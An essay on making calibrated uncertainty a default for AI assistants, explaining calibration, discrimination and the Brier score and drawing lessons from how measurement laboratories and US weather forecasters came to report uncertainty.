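# Calibrated uncertainty as a default for AI assistants, and what the history of uncertainty reporting in science suggests

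## What it means to report uncertainty well, and by default

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude usually write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. One proposed remedy is calibrated uncertainty, in which the assistant states how likely its answer is to be right, and those stated likelihoods match how often it is right over many answers. If this were the default, the assistant would do it without being asked. Scientists, weather forecasters, medical journals, intelligence agencies and central banks have all tried to establish similar habits for their own results, and some of those habits took hold far better than others.

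Which American television station first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*? *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses this question as an example of facts so obscure that they may appear very rarely in a language model's training data. An assistant with no web search might reply "KVOS" or "Probably KVOS, about 60% sure", or it might say that it does not know.

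According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, someone who flatly asserts something represents themselves as knowing it, which is why "How do you know?" is usually a fair response. A user who hears an assistant's answer the same way will take the matter as settled if the assistant gives only a name. Adding "about 60%" gives the user the same name and a reason to check it. An assistant that says it doesn't know, or declines to answer, sends the user elsewhere and spares them a possible error, but it also withholds a name that had a 60% chance of being right.

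Yona and colleagues base their case on the correct answers lost when an assistant abstains. Given a batch of answers that are each 60% likely to be right, an assistant that can only answer flatly or abstain must either present the false 40% as fact or discard the true 60%. They also propose that "hallucination", the usual word for a model's factual errors, should cover only confident errors. That definition slightly favors their case, since a user who acts on the hedged answers will still be wrong four times in ten, but their argument about lost answers doesn't depend on it.

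### Calibration and discrimination

Judging whether "60%" was a good report requires checking many answers for two separate things.

An assistant is calibrated if its claims are true as often as its stated confidence implies. For example, about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence should be true. It is overconfident if fewer are true and underconfident if more are. Discrimination is how well its stated confidence separates true claims from false ones.

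Suppose three assistants answer the same 100 questions, and each gets the same 70 right and the same 30 wrong.

- The uniform assistant attaches "70%" to every answer.
- The sorting assistant attaches "90%" to 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and "40%" to the other 40, of which 16 are right.
- The inflated assistant sorts the answers exactly as the sorting assistant does, but attaches "99%" to the group of 60 and "90%" to the group of 40.

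The uniform assistant is perfectly calibrated, but its figures don't help a user decide what to check. A user with time to verify 40 answers has to pick them at random and will find about 12 of the 30 errors. The sorting assistant is also calibrated, but its user can check the 40 doubtful answers and find 24 errors. The inflated assistant's user could find the same 24 by treating "90%" as a sign of doubt, but anyone who took the figure at face value would expect four errors in that group.

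An assistant can therefore be well calibrated without ranking its right answers above its wrong ones, or the reverse. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) shows this with two predictions, one right and one wrong. Giving both the same confidence can be perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't rank one above the other. Giving the right one a higher figure ranks them perfectly, even if both figures are far too high.

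The common measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (Steyvers and Peters, 2025, *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*). With ties counted as half, the uniform assistant scores 0.5, the same as chance, and the other two score 0.79. Real models score about as well as those two. Yona and colleagues found that published figures for factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation, a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time, with a discrimination of 0.71, can cut its error rate to 5% by abstaining on doubtful questions, but only if it also discards 52% of its right answers. At 0.85 the loss is still about 28%, and it becomes negligible only from about 0.95, well above any figure they found reported for such questions.

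Calibration is also easier to mistake for the whole of good uncertainty reporting than discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model's stated confidence with the agreement among its answers and with a signal from its internal activity. The average gaps between confidence and accuracy were 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037, too close to tell apart. Yet agreement among answers had more than double the resolution of stated confidence, where resolution is the part of a score that reflects discrimination. (The signals covered somewhat different sets of questions, so the comparison is rough.) *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that the confidence models gave to their right and wrong answers largely overlapped. The models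 also gave an answer more confidence when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's, though whose answer it appears to be has no bearing on whether it is true.

It also matters when a model is asked for its confidence. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that in mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence had a discrimination of 0.50 before it attempted a problem and 0.79 after it had worked out an answer. The gain was modest for recalling facts.

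A good average calibration figure can also be misleading, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of commercial models, found them overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. Calibration also depends on the mix of questions. If the uniform assistant gets only half right on a harder set, its "70%" is wrong there, even though the assistant hasn't changed. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe this as the central difficulty in practice, because developers can get good calibration in the laboratory but have no guarantee that it will hold on material unlike the training data.

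### The Brier score

Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, worried that forecasters graded by an arbitrary scheme would try to score well instead of predicting the weather, since working out which forecast will score well may be easier. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, called this "hedging", almost the opposite of what the word means now, and proposed a score that gives forecasters nothing to gain from it. The modern Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over cases, so lower scores are better. Brier added the squared differences for rain and for no rain, so his figures are twice the modern ones.

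Let *p* be the true chance that an answer is right and *q* the confidence that the assistant reports. With probability *p* the answer is right and the penalty is (1 − *q*)²; otherwise the penalty is *q*². The expected penalty is therefore

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

which rearranges to *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The reporter has no control over the first term. The second is zero when *q* = *p* and positive everywhere else, so the honest report is the best one. With *p* = 0.6, reporting 0.6 costs 0.24 on average and reporting certainty costs 0.40. Small distortions are cheap, though: reporting 0.7 costs 0.25.

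Squaring the gap makes an honest report the best strategy. If the penalty were the gap itself, then with *p* = 0.6 an honest report would receive an average penalty of 0.48 and a claim of certainty only 0.40, so people would learn to exaggerate. Similarly, an exam that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a blank or a wrong one rewards guessing, which is why some researchers want AI benchmarks to penalise wrong answers.

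A scoring rule is proper if honest reporting earns the best expected score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) gives the general condition that a forecaster who believes *Q* must expect no smaller penalty from stating any other *P*. If every other statement has a larger expected penalty, the rule is strictly proper. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper. The logarithmic penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, so it is infinite for a false claim of certainty. In the long run, both rules favour a perfect forecaster over everyone else, but they can disagree about which of two imperfect forecasters is better, so choosing between them is partly a judgement about which mistakes matter.

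Brier's score responds to discrimination as well as calibration. A standard decomposition, named after the meteorologist Allan Murphy, starts from the score that a uniform forecast at the average rate would earn (0.21 when 70% of answers are right), subtracts a credit for resolution and adds a charge for miscalibration. For the three assistants it comes out like this:

| Assistant | Errors found in 40 checks | Credit for resolution | Charge for miscalibration | Brier score |
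|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | about 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Sorting | 24 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Inflated | 24 | 0.06 | 0.105 | 0.255 |

The inflated assistant has the worst score even though its confidence contains as much information as the sorting assistant's. Brier had noticed the uniform case in weather forecasting, where a forecaster who can't tell one day from another does best to state the usual frequency of rain every time. A forecaster who gives only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) say that forecasters in general should aim for the sharpest forecasts that calibration allows. They also warn that different forecasters' scores are directly comparable only on exactly the same cases, which applies equally to AI models tested on different questions.

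A proper scoring rule gets forecasters to state what they believe, but it does not make their beliefs accurate. Yona and colleagues would accept a similar limit for language models. Under their standard, "faithful uncertainty", a model's wording should match its internal state, so "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer again. They argue that this is achievable because all the information needed is inside the model. Faithfulness looks like a useful step towards calibration but a poor substitute for it, because a model can repeat the same false answer every time, and a user who asks which station showed the programme wants the correct station.

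### What a report can look like

A percentage is only one way to express uncertainty. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) reviews practice across many fields and ranks nine forms by precision, from giving a full probability distribution down to not mentioning uncertainty and, last, explicitly denying that any exists.

Anyone can score a numerical estimate later, but a number can also imply more precision than it has. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) points out that people tend to hear 50 as approximate and 52 as exact. An assistant that reports "63%" may therefore suggest that it measured something it only estimated. For quantities, a range is more natural. India's 2014 tiger survey put the population between 1,945 and 2,491, with a best estimate of 2,226. Including the best estimate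 helps because readers who see only a range disagree about where in it the truth probably lies.

Probability words are easier to write than numbers but much less precise. Studies that Ulmer and colleagues cite found that people use and interpret "possible" to mean probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%. An assistant that abstains gives the reader no answer.

An assistant can also say what it has not checked, for example that it ran no search or did not test the code it wrote. Van der Bles and colleagues would class this as indirect uncertainty, which is doubt about the evidence behind a claim, as opposed to direct uncertainty about the claim itself. In their example of a criminal trial, uncertainty about whether the suspect is guilty is direct, while doubts about the forensic expert's competence or a contaminated sample are indirect. Merging the two causes confusion. The International Agency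 for Research on Cancer puts processed meat in the same category as cigarettes because the evidence that each causes cancer is equally strong, and the label has confused the public because it doesn't show how large either risk is.

Some questions have no single right answer to which a percentage could apply. A physician can reasonably estimate a 70% chance that a patient has a bacterial infection. But deciding whether to record a suspicion of domestic abuse in the patient's notes is a different kind of problem, Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Quantification*, because reasonable people can read the same situation differently and more data may not settle it. They want each profession to work out collectively how AI systems should express such doubts. In ordinary conversation the distinction is often simpler. "I do not recall" and "It depends what you meant" call for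 different responses, as Yona and colleagues note, and a single score cannot express both.

*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) distinguishes confidence in a particular answer from uncertainty across the possible answers. A model asked to name a cat may give widely varying answers without being ignorant of anything. Strictly, calibration applies only to answers that can turn out right or wrong. Questions without a right answer are therefore exempt, but the exemption is easy to abuse, for example by reporting that "opinions differ" on a question that has a known answer.

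### Option, norm and law

If an assistant gives a confidence figure only on request, the figure is optional, and the people who ask for it are mostly those who already have doubts. A user who believes a smooth, false answer has no reason to ask. A legal duty would solve that problem because a legislature would write the rule and an authority would enforce it, whatever the people under it expect of one another.

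*Social Norms* (2011), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people follow a social norm on condition that they expect others to follow it and to think it ought to be followed. Brushing one's teeth in the morning is a widespread habit but not a norm in this sense, since hardly anyone does it because others do. Another account in the entry stresses that people under a norm may hold each other accountable, through praise or blame, for what they do. A field therefore has a norm of reporting uncertainty when researchers who leave out the margin of error expect colleagues to ask for it.

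A *default* norm applies in ordinary cases without the user having to ask, but allows exceptions when there is a reason for them. For example, the user may have asked for a poem, or a fact may be so secure that giving a figure for its uncertainty would only distract.

With assistants, the developers, their competitors, those who test the models, and the users must hold the expectations about reporting uncertainty. A company can retrain its model and change how it answers millions of people at once, which no professional body can do to its members. But retraining only establishes a practice, which the company could drop in the next release if users complained and nobody held it to account.

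The older cases bear on three questions: what makes a norm of reporting uncertainty last once someone has introduced it, whether readers want to hear about uncertainty, and whether those who report it benefit. On the second, van der Bles and colleagues report that many scientists and officials assume admitting uncertainty makes them look incompetent, while the philosopher Onora O'Neill has suggested that openness might build trust. People can also be badly wrong about what others expect. On the third, forecasters graded by Brier's score do benefit from reporting their doubt, but most people who give answers for a living are not graded that way.

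## Physical measurement: one agreed method for stating uncertainty

Laboratories around the world now share a method for stating how uncertain a measurement is. Before they agreed on it in the early 1990s, a laboratory that reported a mass as 100.00 ± 0.02 grams might have meant that the error could not exceed 0.02 grams, that it probably didn't, or only that repeated weighings had scattered by about that much. Readers often could not tell which. Even at the US national measurement laboratory, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), most results included an uncertainty figure, but staff had no uniform way of estimating it, according to NIST's *International and U.S. perspectives*.

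### From a 1977 request to the 1993 Guide

According to NIST, that laboratory's director, Ernest Ambler, prompted the International Committee for Weights and Measures, which oversees international measurement standards, to take up the question of a common method in 1977. Three years later the committee's bureau near Paris convened experts from eleven national laboratories, who agreed on the five short points of Recommendation INC-1.

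Scientists had usually divided errors into random and systematic. Random errors differ from one reading to the next, so averaging many readings reduces them. A systematic error affects every reading alike, as when a scale always reads slightly heavy, so averaging does not reduce it. Combining both kinds into one figure was hard because scientists could not estimate a shared bias from the scatter of the readings.

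The experts dealt with this by sorting the components of uncertainty according to how the laboratory estimates them. *Measurement Uncertainties* (Collé and Karp, 1987) reproduces the text. Category A holds the components that a laboratory evaluates by statistical methods, and category B those it evaluates "by other means". The laboratory expresses both as standard deviations and combines them by the usual rule. If it multiplies the total by a factor to get a wider margin, it must state the factor. A detailed report should list every component and how the laboratory obtained its value.

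The committee cautiously endorsed these proposals in 1981, asking its bureau to try them in international comparisons and inviting other organisations to test them. The proposals' five points were too few for everyday work, so in 1985 the committee asked ISO, the international standards organisation, for a fuller document. ISO published the 100-page *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* in 1993 on behalf of seven international bodies, including unions of physicists, chemists and clinical chemists. A joint committee of these bodies, the JCGM, now maintains it. The current edition, JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), is the 1995 reprint with minor corrections.

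### How the method works

1. **List the sources of error.** The laboratory writes down how the result depends on each thing that could affect it. The accreditation body PJLA expects the list to cover at least the reference standards, the equipment, conditions such as temperature, the state of the item and the operator's skill.
2. **Evaluate each source.** A Type A evaluation uses the scatter of repeated readings. A Type B evaluation uses anything else, such as a certificate, a manufacturer's specification or past experience with the instrument.
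3. **Express each as a standard deviation,** called a standard uncertainty. If *n* independent readings have a standard deviation *s*, the standard uncertainty of their average is *s*/√*n*. If the laboratory knows only that an error lies within ±*a*, and has no reason to favour any value in that range, the standard uncertainty is *a*/√3.
4. **Combine them.** For independent components, the combined standard uncertainty is the square root of the sum of their squares. If the result responds more strongly to one input than to another, the laboratory first multiplies each component by that sensitivity.
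5. **State an expanded uncertainty.** The laboratory multiplies the combined figure by a coverage factor *k*. With *k* = 2, the interval should contain the true value about 95% of the time, provided that the errors roughly follow a bell curve.

Suppose a technician measures a steel bar nine times. The readings average 250.00 mm, with a standard deviation of 0.09 mm, so the Type A component is 0.09/√9 = 0.03 mm. The certificate for the measuring instrument guarantees only that its error is within ±0.07 mm, which gives a Type B component of 0.07/√3, or about 0.04 mm. The two are independent, so the combined standard uncertainty is

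√(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05 mm

and the technician reports 250.00 ± 0.10 mm, with *k* = 2.

Taking 900 readings instead of nine would cut the first component to 0.003 mm but leave the total at about 0.04 mm, because the instrument's own error would be the same in every reading. In careful work, much of the stated uncertainty can therefore rest on judgement. The technician had to decide that the certificate was trustworthy, that every error within its limits was equally likely, and that nothing else, such as room temperature, mattered enough to go on the list. The Guide acknowledges that it "cannot substitute for critical thinking, intellectual honesty and professional skill".

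### Accreditation, trade and reluctant customers

Calibration laboratories, which check instruments against reference standards, had the most reason to adopt the method. (Their "calibration" is unrelated to the calibration of stated confidence.) They had stated uncertainties for decades. Brinkmann, Higginson and Nielsen, in *Treatment of Measurement Uncertainties in International and European Standards on Acoustics*, written in the mid-2000s, report that the smallest uncertainty a laboratory could achieve became a selling point as trade across European borders grew. Customers could compare these figures only if every laboratory calculated them the same way. The figures also needed outside checking, because laboratories now had a reason to leave out sources of uncertainty.

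A laboratory that wants accreditation has to satisfy an outside assessor. Since 1999, assessors have worked from ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard that requires testing laboratories to have and apply procedures for estimating uncertainty. The British accreditation body's guidance on meeting that standard, UKAS's *The Expression of Uncertainty and Confidence in Measurement* (2022), takes its method from the Guide. PJLA, another accreditation body, requires laboratories to set out their calculations so that an independent reviewer can follow them. Also in 1999, national measurement institutes agreed to recognise one another's calibration certificates. They support this agreement with "key comparisons", in which several institutes measure the same thing and compare results.

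Testing laboratories, which measure things like the noise a machine makes, were slower. Brinkmann and his colleagues report that these laboratories estimated and stated their uncertainties "only exceptionally". They attribute this mainly to a lack of knowledge, but they also noticed that customers did not really like learning that test results are not exact. All three held posts on acoustics standards committees, and they offer this as an observation, without a survey to support it.

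By their account, customers changed their minds when they found a use for the uncertainty figure. Without it, they could not reliably compare two results and often could not tell whether a product complied with a limit. If a machine may emit at most 80 decibels and the test result is 79, the buyer needs to know whether the uncertainty is 0.5 decibels or 3. Manufacturers also wanted other countries to accept their test results so they would not have to repeat the tests.

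ISO/IEC 17025 requires a testing laboratory to be able to estimate the uncertainty of its results but not always to report it, so the customer may never see the figure. This is a weaker norm of disclosing uncertainty by default than the technical methods behind it might suggest.

The change took a lot of effort in acoustics. In 1999 the ISO subcommittee on noise asked its working groups to consider the Guide. The results were mostly unsatisfactory because even the appointed experts knew little about it. In 2003 its parent committee held a seminar for about 100 experts and adopted a firmer policy requiring a clause on uncertainty in each relevant standard. Some groups objected that outdoor noise has too many unknown influences for the Guide's calculation, and others ignored the requirement. Still, within two years the groups had circulated 35 drafts, and all but one included at least some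 information on uncertainty. Nearly 70% showed considerable effort to follow the policy.

The information was sometimes thin. One group revising standards for machinery noise included a table for the sources of uncertainty but left out the data, because nobody yet had any. Where drafts did give figures, some looked too optimistic to the committee's chairman. The committee's secretariat credited the progress to that chairman's personal efforts, including comments on every draft, and saw no pressure from ISO's leadership. (The chairman, Brinkmann, was one of the three authors.)

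Part of the difficulty in medicine and chemistry was that the Guide assumes the thing being measured has essentially one value. This assumption suits the length of a bar better than a count of bacterial colonies. *Report on the GUM Online Survey* (Bich, 2012) summarises about 60 useful replies from the Guide's users, too few to represent them all. The chemists and biologists who replied tended to find the Guide inadequate for their work, and one respondent called its application to clinical testing "poorly accepted in my circles". A medical laboratory quoted by Westgard, a publisher on laboratory quality, keeps uncertainty off its reports and uses it only to decide how many digits to print. Yet the same laboratory said that clinicians and patients often worry about small changes in a result until someone tells them the changes are within the uncertainty, so including it in the reports would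 have helped them.

The JCGM has tried to replace the Guide (GUM), but its minutes refer to "the failure of the revised GUM". ISO/IEC publishes the old text under a different number as *Uncertainty of measurement* (2008), and last confirmed it in August 2025.

### How often the stated uncertainties were too small

A laboratory that states 95% intervals is claiming that about 95% of them contain the true value, so its intervals can be calibrated or miscalibrated, just as an assistant's "95%" can. Nobody can check this directly, because the true value is unknown. Grégis (2018), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, calls this "the problem of unknowability". Researchers can instead compare a measurement with later and better ones, or with other laboratories' measurements of the same thing.

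Henrion and Fischhoff's *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986, reprinted 2002) checked reported uncertainties against later measurements of constants such as the speed of light. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, describe its "surprise index" as the share of new results that fall more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from the old result. Accurate uncertainties would give an index of about 2%, but the actual figures ranged from about 10% to 40%. The 2% benchmark is a little strict because the new result also has an error. If the new result is twice as precise as the old one, accurate uncertainties would give about 4%, still well below the observed range.

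One of their examples is Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge, which was wrong by three standard deviations because he used a faulty value for the viscosity of air. Repeating the experiment with the same value could not have exposed the mistake. Occasionally, the stated uncertainties were too large. *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* notes one exception among the constants that Henrion and Fischhoff examined, where the results clustered so tightly that, given their error bars, the chance of such agreement was only 1 in 200.

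All this predates the Guide, so it cannot show whether a common method helped. For that the best evidence is Bailey (2017), in *Not Normal*, a comparison of 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities by a physicist at the University of Toronto. For each pair of measurements of the same quantity, Bailey divided the difference between the two values by their combined standard uncertainty:

*z* = |*x*₁ − *x*₂| / √(*u*₁² + *u*₂²)

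If one laboratory reports 100 with a standard uncertainty of 3 and another reports 110 with a standard uncertainty of 4, the difference is 10, the combined uncertainty is 5, and *z* is 2. With accurate uncertainties and errors that follow a bell curve, *z* should exceed 2 in only 4.6% of cases. Bailey found many more large disagreements than that in every field:

| Measurements | *z* above 2 | *z* above 3 | *z* above 5 |
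|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from a bell curve | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 23% | 12% |
| Key comparisons (national laboratories) | 23% | 13% | 6.2% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 8.2% | 3.3% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| Medical research | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| Physical constants | 22% | 14% | 7.8% |

The key comparisons matter most here because they come from national laboratories, the kind of institution that devised the method and adopted it first. These laboratories should be the best in the world at stating uncertainty, yet their results differed by more than two combined standard uncertainties five times as often as they should have. An interval covering 95% of the differences would have to extend to 5.7 combined standard uncertainties instead of 1.96. Selective publication is an unlikely explanation, since participants in such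 comparisons know neither the expected value nor one another's results.

Bailey also made a rough before-and-after comparison by looking only at measurements made since 2000. Large disagreements remained about as common for most kinds of data. He was not testing the Guide, and some of these fields have their own conventions, but a marked improvement in calibration after 1993 should have been visible.

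The stated figures were still informative. Bailey concluded that researchers judge the typical size of their errors fairly well, and that the problem is the rare large errors. These often come from a source that nobody had listed. For the first five years of an electron collider near Geneva, nobody knew that stray current from electric trains was disturbing its magnets. At NIST, several measurements of radioactive half-lives disagreed with other laboratories' results until staff discovered that a ring holding the samples had been slowly slipping for 35 years. Other large errors are blunders. For example, a laboratory measuring radioactivity in water reported 139,352 ± 0.82 units for a sample whose true value was about 31.

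Laboratories that measure Newton's gravitational constant account for every source of error they can identify, as *Bayesian model selection* (2021) points out, yet their results scatter far more than their stated uncertainties allow. The international committee that recommends values for physical constants reviewed 11 measurements for its 2010 report and found no good reason to discard any. It instead multiplied all their uncertainties by 14, according to *Reliable uncertainties in indirect measurements* (2017).

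Better calibration is possible, though. Bailey separately analyzed the six national laboratories that had reported the most key comparisons in physical metrology, which covers quantities such as length, mass and electricity. In the curve he fitted to their results, *z* exceeds 2 about 5% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected if the stated uncertainties are accurate. For the same laboratories' chemical measurements, such as mercury in salmon or chromium in steel, the rate is about 28%. The institutions and the format were the same, so neither can explain the difference. Bailey credits the physical results to great care, shared methods and regular comparisons. Requiring AI assistants to attach a percentage to every answer would likewise provide a format, but someone would still have to check whether the percentages were accurate.

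Laboratories that share a method can share its bias and agree on a wrong value, so Bailey's numbers, including the good figure, probably understate how often measurements miss the true value. He also mentions a key comparison that left out the results for one quantity because some laboratories had reported "incorrect results". Omitting them would make the published record look more consistent than the measurements were.

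### Investigating uncertainty without a number

Scientists investigated the uncertainty of their measurements long before they agreed on how to express it. In *Uncertainty*, Beauchemin and Staley (2026) argue that this investigation is essential to measurement, but that expressing the uncertainty as a number is not. When scientists investigate what could have made a result come out differently and report what they found, others can judge whether they can rely on the result for their own purposes.

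Their main examples are measurements of the speed of light. In 1849 Hippolyte Fizeau sent a beam through the gaps of a spinning cogwheel to a distant mirror and calculated the light's speed from how fast the wheel had to turn to block the returning beam. He published no uncertainty, but he averaged 28 measurements and got consistent results when he varied the optical aperture, the distance to the mirror and the speed of the wheel. He also promised the French Academy of Sciences a fuller account so that its members could examine the details.

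Alfred Cornu repeated the experiment in the 1870s and reported 300,400 ± 300 kilometres per second. The ±300 was the precision he had aimed for at the outset, not a figure he calculated from the possible errors. He spent at least 75 pages on those errors and argued that each source was small enough to fit within the margin. Beauchemin and Staley think the figure was useful to him, though they note that metrologists today might find this approach inadequate. The accepted value is 299,792 kilometres per second, so Cornu was wrong by about twice his stated margin. His 75 pages were still useful, because anyone planning a better experiment could see which errors he had considered and how he had dealt with them.

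Beauchemin and Staley accept that a numerical uncertainty has uses that a description lacks. It helps physicists decide whether a result is precise enough to choose between two theories. The 1983 definition of the metre fixed the value of the speed of light, which made sense only because measurements had reduced the uncertainty to about one metre per second. If nobody had quantified that uncertainty, fixing the value would have passed an unknown amount of variation on to every measurement that depends on the metre.

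Their argument works best for expert readers. Members of the Academy could judge whether Fizeau had varied the right things, but a customer buying a noise test usually can't, and neither can most people who ask an AI assistant about a field other than their own. An assistant that lists the sources it checked gives its user something like Fizeau's account, which helps to the extent that the user knows what a thorough check looks like. A description is also much harder to score than a stated figure. Bailey could count how often laboratories had understated their uncertainty because the laboratories had published figures that later measurements could contradict.

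## Weather forecasting: the chance of rain

A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow will know by tomorrow night whether it rained. A laboratory may wait decades for a measurement good enough to show that its error bar was too small, so forecasters are much better placed to learn how reliable their own estimates are. American forecasters have given the public probabilities of rain nationwide since 1965.

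### From Roswell to the whole country

Meteorologists long credited W. E. Cooke with the first explicit treatment of uncertainty in weather forecasts, in 1906, though Murphy notes in *The Early History of Probability Forecasts* (1998) that parts of the reasoning are older. According to Stallard's *An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting*, the US Weather Bureau's office in Roswell, New Mexico, was issuing numerical probabilities for the Pecos Valley by 1920. Most forecasters used words instead. Stallard, who worked in the Bureau's Philadelphia office in the 1960s, complained that some colleagues wrote "chance" to mean 50% and others to mean less than 20%. Forecasters also often predicted "rain" or "no rain" to avoid criticism, when they lacked the skill to do so accurately.

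Hazen Bedke, a regional director of the Bureau, wrote in 1965 that he knew of no scientific opposition to probabilities, only a fear that the public would not understand them. He was introducing *Some Notes on Probability Forecasting* (Diemer, 1965). The paper also answers the technical objections that forecasters had no objective method for calculating the probabilities and could not tell 10% from 20% by judgement. Diemer replied with records from several offices where forecasters had done so. He conceded that a small minority of the public would always want the forecaster to decide for them, but he thought most people could learn. Seattle and St. Louis already used probabilities in their local forecasts, as did San Francisco in winter, and he reported "favorable acceptance" wherever forecasters had introduced them properly.

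Diemer also pointed out that plain forecasts already involve probabilities. Suppose it rains after 5% of a forecaster's "no rain" forecasts and 60% of the "rain" ones. The forecaster is in effect using those two probabilities without telling anyone what they are. Someone also has to decide how likely rain must be before the forecast changes from "no rain" to "rain". One forecaster may mention snow at the slightest possibility while another waits for strong evidence, even if both think it equally likely. Diemer thought users should make this decision because their needs differ.

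The Bureau, later renamed the National Weather Service, began its nationwide programme that year. Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*, say that forecasters and the public both resisted the probabilities at first but came to see them as an important part of the forecast.

### How forecasters became calibrated

From February 1963 to January 1965, Stallard's office tested whether its forecasters could judge the chance of rain. They issued probabilities four times a day, and "rain" meant a measurable amount at the airport. These are the results for forecasts 12 to 24 hours ahead:

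| Stated chance of rain | Number of forecasts | How often it rained |
|---|---|---|
| About 2% | 781 | 3% |
| 10% | 198 | 10% |
| 20% | 157 | 19% |
| 30% | 68 | 33% |
| 40% | 49 | 37% |
| 50% | 23 | 52% |
| 60% | 61 | 61% |
| 70% | 32 | 69% |
| 80% | 35 | 80% |
| 90% | 41 | 83% |
| Above 90% | 18 | 89% |

Up to 80%, the stated chance is never more than three points off. Forecasters were somewhat overconfident above that, though on few forecasts.

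At 36 to 48 hours ahead, the forecasters' probabilities were still roughly calibrated on the whole but were much less able to distinguish wet periods from dry ones. Their Brier score was only 5% better than if they had given the usual frequency of rain every time, compared with 41% better at 12 to 24 hours. Stallard concluded that the average forecaster could not make ten-point distinctions above 40% that far ahead, and recommended 20-point steps for most of that range.

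In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), the meteorologist Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler, of Indiana University's business school, similarly concluded that forecasters in the national programme could state reliable probabilities for both precipitation and temperature. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, summarises their finding that when forecasters gave a 70% chance of rain, it rained 70% of the time. The forecasts also distinguished wet periods from dry ones. Brier scores in the 1977 sample were about 31% better than forecasting the usual frequency of rain would have earned, according to Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*. Murphy and Winkler later found improvements of 57% for same-day forecasts in the cooler half of the year and 37% in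 the warmer half.

Forecasters could learn easily from their work because they faced nearly the same question every day, knew how often it usually rained, and found out within a day or two whether it had rained. Results also accumulated quickly. This mattered because it takes many 40% forecasts by the same person to show how that person is doing, as *Some Proposals for Modifying the Probability of Precipitation Program* (Sangster and Manker, 1986) explains. Verification tables therefore typically listed how often it had rained after each stated probability, for both the forecasters and the computer guidance they used.

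Sangster and Manker compared the forecaster's probabilities with the guidance case by case. In a winter trial in the central United States, Sangster forecast a 50% chance of rain on 38 occasions when the guidance was 30%. It rained on 20 of them, so he was right to go higher. When he forecast 70% and the guidance was 90%, it rained 89% of the time, so he should have kept the guidance's figure.

Everyone also used the same measure, the Brier score, and Diemer assured his colleagues that they could not improve their scores by reporting probabilities they didn't believe. The Weather Service published the results. The *National Weather Service public forecast verification summary, April 1973 to March 1978* (1981) compared local offices' forecasts with the computer guidance and found that the forecasters did better, but by a shrinking margin.

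Long experience seems to have mattered less. Diemer describes students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who gave reliable probabilities even though they had never forecast before and had studied weather charts for only a few weeks. Their instructors gave reliable probabilities for wind, visibility and temperature as well as rain, so the questions don't have to be identical. Professional forecasters in Salt Lake City, despite their experience, were reliable only up to about 20% and increasingly overstated the chance of rain above that.

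Forecasters still had motives other than the common score. In *Probability Forecasts*, Murphy and Winkler (1974) surveyed 689 Weather Service forecasters and found that about half were influenced by how they thought the public would interpret the figures. Some moved their forecasts towards a plain yes or no, and others towards the usual frequency of rain.

### What people think "30%" refers to

The official forecast gives the chance that at least 0.01 inch of rain will fall at any given point in the forecast area during a stated period. Critics of the programme cited surveys in which many people misunderstood this definition. But those surveys did not test whether people understood forecasts without a probability any better, or whether the number caused the confusion.

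In *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) asked 79 people in Eugene, Oregon, most of them students, what event a rain forecast refers to and what its probability means. When the forecast gave a 30% chance of rain, 39% knew that it referred to rain at a particular point, while 56% thought it meant rain somewhere in the area. When the forecast was "precipitation is likely today", with no number, 28% chose the right event. The difference was not statistically significant, but it gives no evidence that removing the number would have helped. Most people understood the probability itself, with 65% answering one question about it correctly and 90% another. Two-thirds found a number more useful, and a quarter preferred words.

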